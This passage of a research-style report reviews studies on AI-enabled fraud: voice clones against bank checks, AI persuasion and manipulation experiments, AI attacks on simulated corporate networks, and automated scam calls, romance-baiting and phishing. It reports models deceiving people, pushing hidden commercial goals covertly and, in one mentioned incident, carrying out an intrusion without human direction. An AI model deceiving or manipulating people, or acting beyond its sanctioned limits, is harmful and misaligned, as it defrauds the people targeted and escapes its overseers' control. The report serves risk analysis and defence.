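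Voice-based identity checks, such as those used by banks, compare a caller's voice with a stored sample and decide whether they match. Tang and Groh found that the four most accurate speaker-recognition models had equal error rates below 2%. This means that when each model is set to wrongly reject genuine speakers at the same rate as it wrongly accepts other people, that rate is below 2%.

A model's accuracy on Tang and Groh's labels doesn't make it secure against clones, because the labels give a clone the same identity as the person it copies, so accepting the clone counts as correct. Tang and Groh expect a bank's system trained on such labels to accept clones, including some that people would hear as a different speaker.

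Tang and Groh suggest training models to flag those clones using listeners' judgements instead. But their listeners rejected 31% of genuine matches. A check that imitated them closely would turn away many real customers, so it makes more sense as a second layer than as a replacement.

Error rates from live banking systems are harder to establish. Akif Khan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warned at its London security summit that fake voices threaten automated voice authentication (Gartner, 2025), but his warning doesn't establish how often these systems fail. A bank can count the cloned voices it catches, but one that gets through looks like an ordinary customer until someone complains. To measure the miss rate, the bank would have to attack its own system with a known number of clones, over real phone lines and with its other checks switched on.

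### What general-purpose products offer

The products in these experiments came from the main AI laboratories and from speech specialists. OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Veo 3.1 and SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine produced the realistic faces and short videos. OpenAI and Google also sell synthetic speech. Bhatti and colleagues tried both and judged OpenAI's highly natural, but chose Play.ht because it gave them finer control over delivery. The voice clones in Tang and Groh's study came from a speech specialist. An impostor can therefore get much of the necessary material from general-purpose products and use a specialist's product to clone a particular voice.

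Commercial services restrict some uses. Shykula and colleagues reached the commercial video generators through a platform called Higgsfield, whose restrictions kept them from using those generators for videos in the official statements category, which was mostly footage of politicians and other public figures. The providers rejected only six of 800 requests for casual videos and studio interviews. Those requests described a person's appearance without naming anyone, so the low refusal rate doesn't show how strictly the providers block copies of real people.

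Restrictions on commercial products also have limited reach. The clips that people found hardest to detect came from LTX 2.3, which users can run on their own hardware without a provider reviewing their requests. Restrictions can make impersonation less convenient, but they can't remove the capability while comparable models are available to download.

### What company surveys can show

The most widely quoted figures on deepfakes in business come from a Gartner survey of 297 heads of cybersecurity between March and May 2026. According to *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026), 41% reported at least one incident involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call in the previous 12 months, and 36% reported one on a video call. Email attacks were more common, at 79%.

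These figures show that security chiefs believe they are encountering deepfakes on calls, but not how often the deepfakes work. Hinton (2026) points out in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* that a detected attempt counts the same as a successful one. A company with one strange call also counts the same as a company with 50.

The answers also depend on what people noticed. The total excludes impersonations that nobody recognised and may include genuine callers with a flat voice and a bad connection. In the scam-call experiment, some participants similarly mistook human recordings for AI.

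Gartner's own figures show no increase, contrary to Gibson's headline. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) gave 43% for audio calls and 37% for video calls, from a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders. With samples of about 300, chance alone could move either figure by five or six points, so the small fall isn't meaningful.

*Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a much higher figure from another 2026 survey, in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a "suspected" deepfake incident in the past year. The surveys covered different people and used different questions, and a suspected incident is easier to report than a confirmed one. To estimate how often impersonation succeeds, researchers would need to know how many attempts reached employees, how many of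 those involved synthetic media, and how many ended with the employee handing over money or access.

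## How persuasive are current systems, and do voice and video add to it?

In text conversations, current AI systems change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do, and they can also get people to act. Most of the experiments concern politics, shopping or charity, but they are relevant to fraud because an impostor who sounds exactly like the chief executive still has to persuade the employee to pay. It is much less clear whether a voice or a face makes AI systems more persuasive, because few researchers have compared similar systems with and without one.

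### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated. Ratings can drift without any argument, so the effect is the difference between the two groups' changes in rating. If agreement rises from 40 to 55 out of 100 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the effect is 13 points.

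Researchers report persuasion effects in several easily confused units. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives three figures for one open conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The conversation moved answers by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). When the researchers treated one question as a yes-or-no vote, the shift was 21 percentage points. This last figure counts people who changed sides, so it isn't comparable with a 13-point move on an agreement scale.

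Changing people's attitudes is different from getting them to act. Signing a petition or giving money takes at least a little more commitment than agreeing with a survey statement. People who are convinced may still do nothing, and some victims of telephone scams comply without being convinced.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders who had a financial stake in the result. Across four experiments, the models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the three experiments that measured opinions, a human or an AI model argued for one of ten British policies in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

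| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Many came back for another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

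The AI models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

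Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Opinions and actions

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

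Experiments with petitions found similar results. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies it was 0.18. Arguing from facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that mixed all the techniques. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures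 came mainly from people who already did.

Fifteen and eight data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, particularly since the strategies differed so little in their effect on signing. Still, a developer can't assume that a model with a low score on changing opinions is also bad at getting people to act.

Shopping experiments come closer to a financial decision. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, and secretly promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked the promoted books higher, 22.4% picked one. With a chatbot that only listed the promoted books first, 26.8% did, and with a chatbot told to push them, 61.2% did.

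Fewer than a quarter of the people in that last group reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it was less persuasive (40.7%), but even fewer people noticed. An upfront warning and a visible "Sponsored" label did not significantly change how many people chose a promoted book. However, these participants had come for a book and lost little by choosing one over another.

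### Manipulation in policy, finance and health

Persuasion can offer people evidence to weigh, or it can bypass their reasoning, for example with false urgency or exaggerated fears. Google DeepMind's researchers call the second kind manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same goal but an instruction not to deceive. A third group read one-sided arguments on cards.

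The model was most effective in finance, where participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Among people whose first choice went against the model's goal, 65% switched after the manipulative conversation and 62% after the other conversation, compared with 35% after reading cards. Participants could then stake a real bonus on whichever plan they had settled on, and 62%, 60% and 52% respectively did so. These stakes therefore reflect confidence in the plan as well as the model's influence.

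In health, participants chose between two invented supplements, and only the manipulative version changed more minds than the cards. About one person in ten in each group gave up bonus money to try a supplement. Participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

Using more manipulative tactics didn't reliably make the model more influential. In the policy experiments, the explicit instructions raised the share of replies containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, yet the two versions of the model were about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's output therefore measures its propensity to manipulate but is a poor guide to how well it succeeds.

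### Why the results differ

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the individual results varied far more than chance would explain, with AI more persuasive than humans in some comparisons and less persuasive in others.

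Older evidence explains some of the gap between this review and the 2026 experiments. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 tested a single written message instead of a conversation, so the model could not answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static message with one OpenAI model and 52% more with another.

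Hölbling and colleagues examined three features together (AI model, format and subject), which explained about 82% of the variation between studies. But none of the three was significant by itself, and with only 12 data points, a statistical model with several factors can fit well by chance.

Measured persuasiveness also depends on the comparison group and the participants' country, and a single score would hide these differences. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with an unrelated chat, while Akbulut and colleagues compared it with cards presenting one-sided arguments, which were themselves persuasive. The health cards changed more minds than the cards on the other two subjects, so the model looked weaker on health. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

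### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers pay people to have the conversation under study. Velez and colleagues instead built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight more. One version argued against the user's existing view of basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Some users of the ordinary version had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

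The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 standard deviation shift from the one open conversation. On the yes-or-no question, the covert effect was about 1 percentage point and wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. Even among people who did hear the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Their exposure was slight, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

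The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the covert arguments might have been weeks old. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the survey. For those who heard the arguments, the estimate rose to 0.14, so fading probably explains some but not all of the difference. Users of the covert version also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

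The book experiment shows that persuasion can work even when it is secret. Every conversation in that experiment was about the decision the chatbot was meant to influence, and the person made that decision at the end.

### What this implies for fraud

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy. That conclusion doesn't apply to fraud. A fraudster who calls an employee can bring up a bank transfer directly instead of waiting for the subject to arise. If the employee sends the money during the call, it doesn't help that the persuasive effect fades later.

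An experiment can also miss a small average effect that matters to a fraudster. Suppose a better script raised the share of employees who pay from 1% to 2%. An experiment would need over 2,000 people in each group to detect that change reliably. But a fraudster who called 1,000 employees would still get about ten more of them to pay, and one payment can be worth millions.

However, there are good reasons not to treat the persuasion results as success rates for fraud. Participants who gave away part of a £1 bonus risked far less than an employee who wires company funds and could be fired for it. They were also paid to take part, whereas an employee can hang up. The technique that best changes opinions, presenting many facts about a policy, has no obvious equivalent in a request for an urgent payment. Experiments with phishing messages and scam calls are more informative about fraud because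 they measure whether people comply.

### Do a voice and a face add anything?

The most direct test is *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), an experiment with 576 Americans. Some talked aloud with an animated character about sustainable shopping, while others typed to a text chatbot or had no conversation. The character was a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. Before and after, participants chose between ordinary and low-packaging versions of four products in a simulated shop.

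The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because both had similarly neutral instructions and the same environmental facts. People who talked to the woman chose about 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four. The text chatbot did no better than no conversation.

That substantial difference appeared only in the simulated shop. The unnamed woman had no significant advantage over text on environmental attitudes, and none of the characters made people more willing than the control group to donate or share climate information. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect came from the voice, the picture or speaking aloud. And the text chatbot had no effect on product choice, though other text chatbots have proved highly persuasive, so it may have been a weak baseline.

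Other experiments show that spoken AI can persuade, but not that speech makes it more persuasive. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people talk aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o about feminism, in an experiment with 616 participants. The model moved opinions towards whichever position the researchers had assigned it, though they hadn't told it to persuade anyone. The experiment had no text version for comparison, and Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice with text as sparse. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), spoken conversations also changed opinions more than a control conversation did, but only 24 people took part in the audio version, and they could read a transcript as they listened.

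Some experiments change too much at once to isolate the effect of the medium. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that compares a text chatbot with a short video of a human advocate. Any difference in persuasion could come from the video, the human speaker, or the chance to reply to the chatbot.

Older research suggests that voice and video have a modest effect at most. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wittenberg and others in which political video was only slightly more persuasive than the same kind of message in text. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn mention an earlier AI system, Future You, whose text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects.

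Speech could plausibly make an AI model more persuasive or less. Stanford's business school describes research in which people judged a speaker as more intelligent and competent when they heard the message than when they read it. But speech would also slow the model down. At about 150 words a minute, the 294-word replies that beat the debaters would each take about two minutes to say, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. If the advantage in text comes from the volume of claims, much of it could disappear in a phone call.

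For impersonation, it matters more whether sounding like someone the listener knows makes a caller more persuasive. The Thunberg and Watson characters did not significantly outperform the unnamed woman in the simulated shop. But participants knew they were talking to AI simulations, and neither celebrity had any authority over them. An employee who believes the chief executive is calling may comply because of who is asking, before hearing any argument. None of these experiments varied the caller's apparent identity and the quality of the conversation separately, so they can't show whether a cloned voice and a persuasive model achieve more together than their separate effects would suggest.

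## How well can current systems attack computers and carry out long plans?

Theft from a protected network, unlike payment fraud, takes skill in breaking into computers and usually the ability to follow a plan through dozens of steps. The best current models have both abilities, at least in simulations. In November 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a well-secured simulated company network in all 12 attempts without human help, although nobody was defending the network.

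### Three kinds of test

The simplest cyber tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model gets a small program or website with a deliberate weakness and must find a hidden piece of text. These puzzles are cheap to run and easy to score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level puzzles from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news.

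Other tests use flaws in real software, which makes them closer to an attacker's work, but their scores depend heavily on which flaws they contain. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym. Some of the drop could come from training data that covered the older flaws, and some from harder targets. A risk model based on benchmark scores would produce very different estimates for the two versions of ExploitBench.

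A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network. The model gets a goal, such as taking control of one part of the network, and has to work out how to reach it. It must find out what is on the network, decide what to try first, remember what it learned hours earlier and abandon approaches that aren't working. A range therefore tests hacking and planning together. If the model fails, its score alone doesn't show which of the two it lacked.

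Two models can have fairly close scores on separate skills but very different results on a cyber range. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on individual challenges. The older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. On AISI's hardest range, Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every run it completed. AISI's tasks may have been harder than Irregular's, so we can't attribute the larger gap to planning.

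### The Zero Energy result

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route built in for models to find. AISI wanted to see whether a model could discover and exploit a route by itself (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

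Each model started on a machine with a connection to the network but no login details for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

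GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Ten attempts at its median price would cost less than $2,000, so the price of running the model would hardly limit a criminal group.

The result comes with several conditions:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test therefore measured what the models can do, and a member of the public using the released product might get a refusal instead.
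- The machines ran automated protection software, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to an intrusion.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.
- One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

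The setup error let the models skip a stage, which matters most for judging the whole attack. If that stage would have been a bottleneck, the perfect score overstates what they could do against the intended network. The rest of the task still wasn't easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs also don't establish that it always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

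### How quickly the results changed

AISI's easier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

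| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The improvement from three successes to six could be chance, because ten attempts is a small sample. But chance can't plausibly explain the change from occasional success on a weak network in spring to consistent success on a much stronger one by the end of the year. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer. The NCSC titled its own article *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

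Evaluators disagree somewhat about how far the new ability extends. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The two findings may be compatible, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had some protections switched off.

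### Measuring plans by the length of the task

Cyber ranges test planning only as part of hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates how well AI systems work on their own, uses a broader measure. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, then finds the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

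A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, and is easily confused with how long the model can keep running. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 15.4 hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed for Zero Energy is therefore not its time horizon, and an expert might have needed much longer.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025. Its horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, though this figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks.

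Horizons have grown quickly since then. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

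The direction of the trend is much more certain than the exact numbers. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the other 26. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection. METR added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

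Equal increases on the chart may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for them. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

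METR's original tasks also had answers that a computer could check. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. In a summary that Anthropic could edit before publication, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

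An attacker breaking into a network can usually tell right away whether a step worked, because a login, for example, either succeeds or fails. Fraud against a person gives much vaguer feedback. An employee who stops replying for two days might be suspicious, busy, or waiting for a manager's approval. Evidence that a model can complete week-long software tasks therefore doesn't show that it could carry out a week-long deception.

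### Why small errors matter in long attacks

As in the three-stage fraud, the chances of independent steps multiply, so an attack with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ if each step succeeds with probability p. A 20-step attack has a 36% chance of success (0.95²⁰) if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and an 82% chance if each succeeds 99% of the time.

The same formula helps explain why results on ranges can change abruptly. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, completing all of them 30% of the time would require a 96.3% success rate on each step, and completing them 60% of the time would require 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step, which a test of single skills could easily miss, would double the success rate of the whole attack.

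These calculations assume that one failed step ends the attack, but real agents can often notice a mistake and try again. The table shows how retrying affects a 20-step attack where each try succeeds 95% of the time.

| After a failed step | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ends | 95% | 36% |
| The agent notices half its failures and retries once | 97.4% | 59% |
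| The agent notices every failure and retries once | 99.75% | 95% |

Learning to recover from errors can help an agent as much as making fewer of them. An agent that always notices a failure and retries once can do better than one that gets each step right 99% of the time but never recovers.

The table optimistically assumes that every retry has the same 95% chance of success, and METR's results for GPT-5 show why that may be wrong. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same approach helps only with the mixed group. An agent has to try something different to pass a step it always fails, which is why it matters that the Astra models tested hypotheses and repaired their own tools.

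An attacker can also repeat the whole attack, so a success rate of 3 in 10 on a cyber range is reassuring only if something prevents further attempts.

### Operating a computer from the screen

Multimodal models can also use a computer the way a person does. Software sends the model a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the software carries out that action and sends back a new screenshot. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, describes this as one of GPT-6 Astra's hallmark features.

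Screen control matters for capability combinations because it lets a model use programs that other software can't easily operate. A model that has won an employee's trust could use it to read a mailbox or fill in a payment form. Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, measure little of this ability because attackers can do most of their work on a network through typed commands.

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the state of the art in computer and browser use, but that ranking doesn't show how often it fails. The most relevant score in OpenAI's announcement is 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. Astra also used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. These results are good evidence that it can learn how a new environment works, but an office computer is messier, with slow pages, unexpected pop-ups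 and actions that can't be undone.

If a model gets each click right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a 50-click task only about 61% of the time. A model that does correct itself can easily recover from opening the wrong menu, but may not be able to recover from sending an email to the wrong person.

### Alert defenders and human targets

A mistake only delays the attacker on a range without defenders, but on a monitored network every extra action risks detection. If each action in the 20-step attack had a 2% chance of being detected, and detection ended the attack, an agent that notices every failed step and retries it once would succeed 62% of the time instead of 95%.

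Current models also seem relatively weak at avoiding detection, the skill that matters most against an alert security team. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

However, many organisations don't have alert defenders. Human testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gained broad control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations in an exercise. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Real attackers also don't always need the skills that Zero Energy demands. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of them relied on new kinds of weakness, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked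 rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

The other large omission is real users, so a model couldn't ring an employee at Zero Energy and ask for a password. This makes the range harder than a real company in one way, because attackers often use that route. AISI's test therefore can't show whether the ability to deceive staff would get a model further or only give it a second way in. The test also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who could make the phone calls and leave the technical work to the model.

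## What has happened when these capabilities were used together?

Researchers have connected language models to telephones, web searches and image generators, and in experiments these systems have often deceived people or other AI systems. In real attacks, AI has usually handled some stages while people chose the target and did the rest. The clearest case of AI systems carrying out a long intrusion without human direction was an accident at OpenAI in 2026. Few of the experiments and none of the incidents include a comparison with one capability removed, so the effect of combining capabilities is hard to determine.

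### An automated scam call

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with ViKing, a complete system for vishing, or phishing by voice. ViKing combined separate commercial products for transcription, conversation and speech, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the language model, and called people over ordinary phone lines. It used stock voices, so the experiment tested conversation and synthetic speech together but not the imitation of someone the listener knew.

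The 240 participants played secretaries at an invented company. They received fictitious secrets, such as a password and the chief executive's direct number, and each took three calls without being told that the callers were AI. One of the three callers tried to extract a secret, and 124 participants (52%) revealed it.

Warnings greatly reduced disclosure. Of the 60 people told only to act professionally, 46 (77%) disclosed the secret. Of another 60, who were told that the company had already suffered attacks by phone and that employees had to protect its information, 20 (33%) disclosed it.

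These rates may overstate what ViKing would have achieved in a real office, because the secrets were worthless and the role encouraged participants to help callers. On the other hand, ViKing used a model from 2023, and its separate parts didn't always work well together. When participants spelled out a password slowly, the system often treated a pause as the end of the answer and interrupted them.

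The experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it doesn't measure uplift. A practised fraudster might have got secrets from more than 52% of the same participants. ViKing's main advantage could be its low cost, between $0.50 and $1.16 per successful attack. At that price, a fraudster could afford a much lower success rate.

There is little newer evidence from live calls. *ScamAgents* (2025) compared 50 AI-generated scam dialogues with transcripts of 50 real scam calls. Human raters found the real calls slightly more plausible (3.6 against 3.4) and more persuasive (3.9 against 3.6). The system never called anyone. Bhatti and colleagues found that listeners struggle to recognise synthetic voices in scam scripts, but their participants only listened to recordings and had no information to disclose.

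*Aegis* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents that answer the phone. Human speakers got past identity checks more often than synthetic voices did, possibly because they improvised better. Only three people took part, so this is only weak evidence that automated callers are still limited by their ability to improvise live.

### A week of messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with human operators in romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone befriends or courts a victim over weeks of messages and then steers them towards a fake investment. For a week, 22 people exchanged texts with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was an AI agent.

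Participants trusted the AI agent more than the human operators and complied with its requests more often (46% compared with 18%). In a group of 22, that is roughly ten people against four, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The agent had to converse well and keep up a consistent character for a week, without a voice or a face. The experiment covered only trust-building and didn't test whether people would hand over their savings.

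Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, most of them low-level workers and many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Senior staff then took over to get the money. The insiders said the gangs already use language models. For the occasional video call, some workers use deepfake software and others bring in a human stand-in.

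If most of the work is conversation, a model that can only converse could let a gang approach many more victims while a few people handle the other tasks. Adding a cloned voice might help with the rare victim who insists on a call, but it may add less to the total harm than automating the conversation does.

### Personalised phishing

Phishing messages are meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or revealing information. Spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient, which takes research as well as writing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) automated both steps in a field experiment with about 7,700 people at a university. Software searched the web for information linked to each recipient's email address, and language models used the results to write a personal message.

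A smaller experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), compared spear phishing by AI and by human experts on 101 participants. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers what they would do with AI-written messages that they knew were simulated phishing.

| Study | Outcome | Control or least personal message | Personalised by AI | Personalised by people |
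|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Clicks | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
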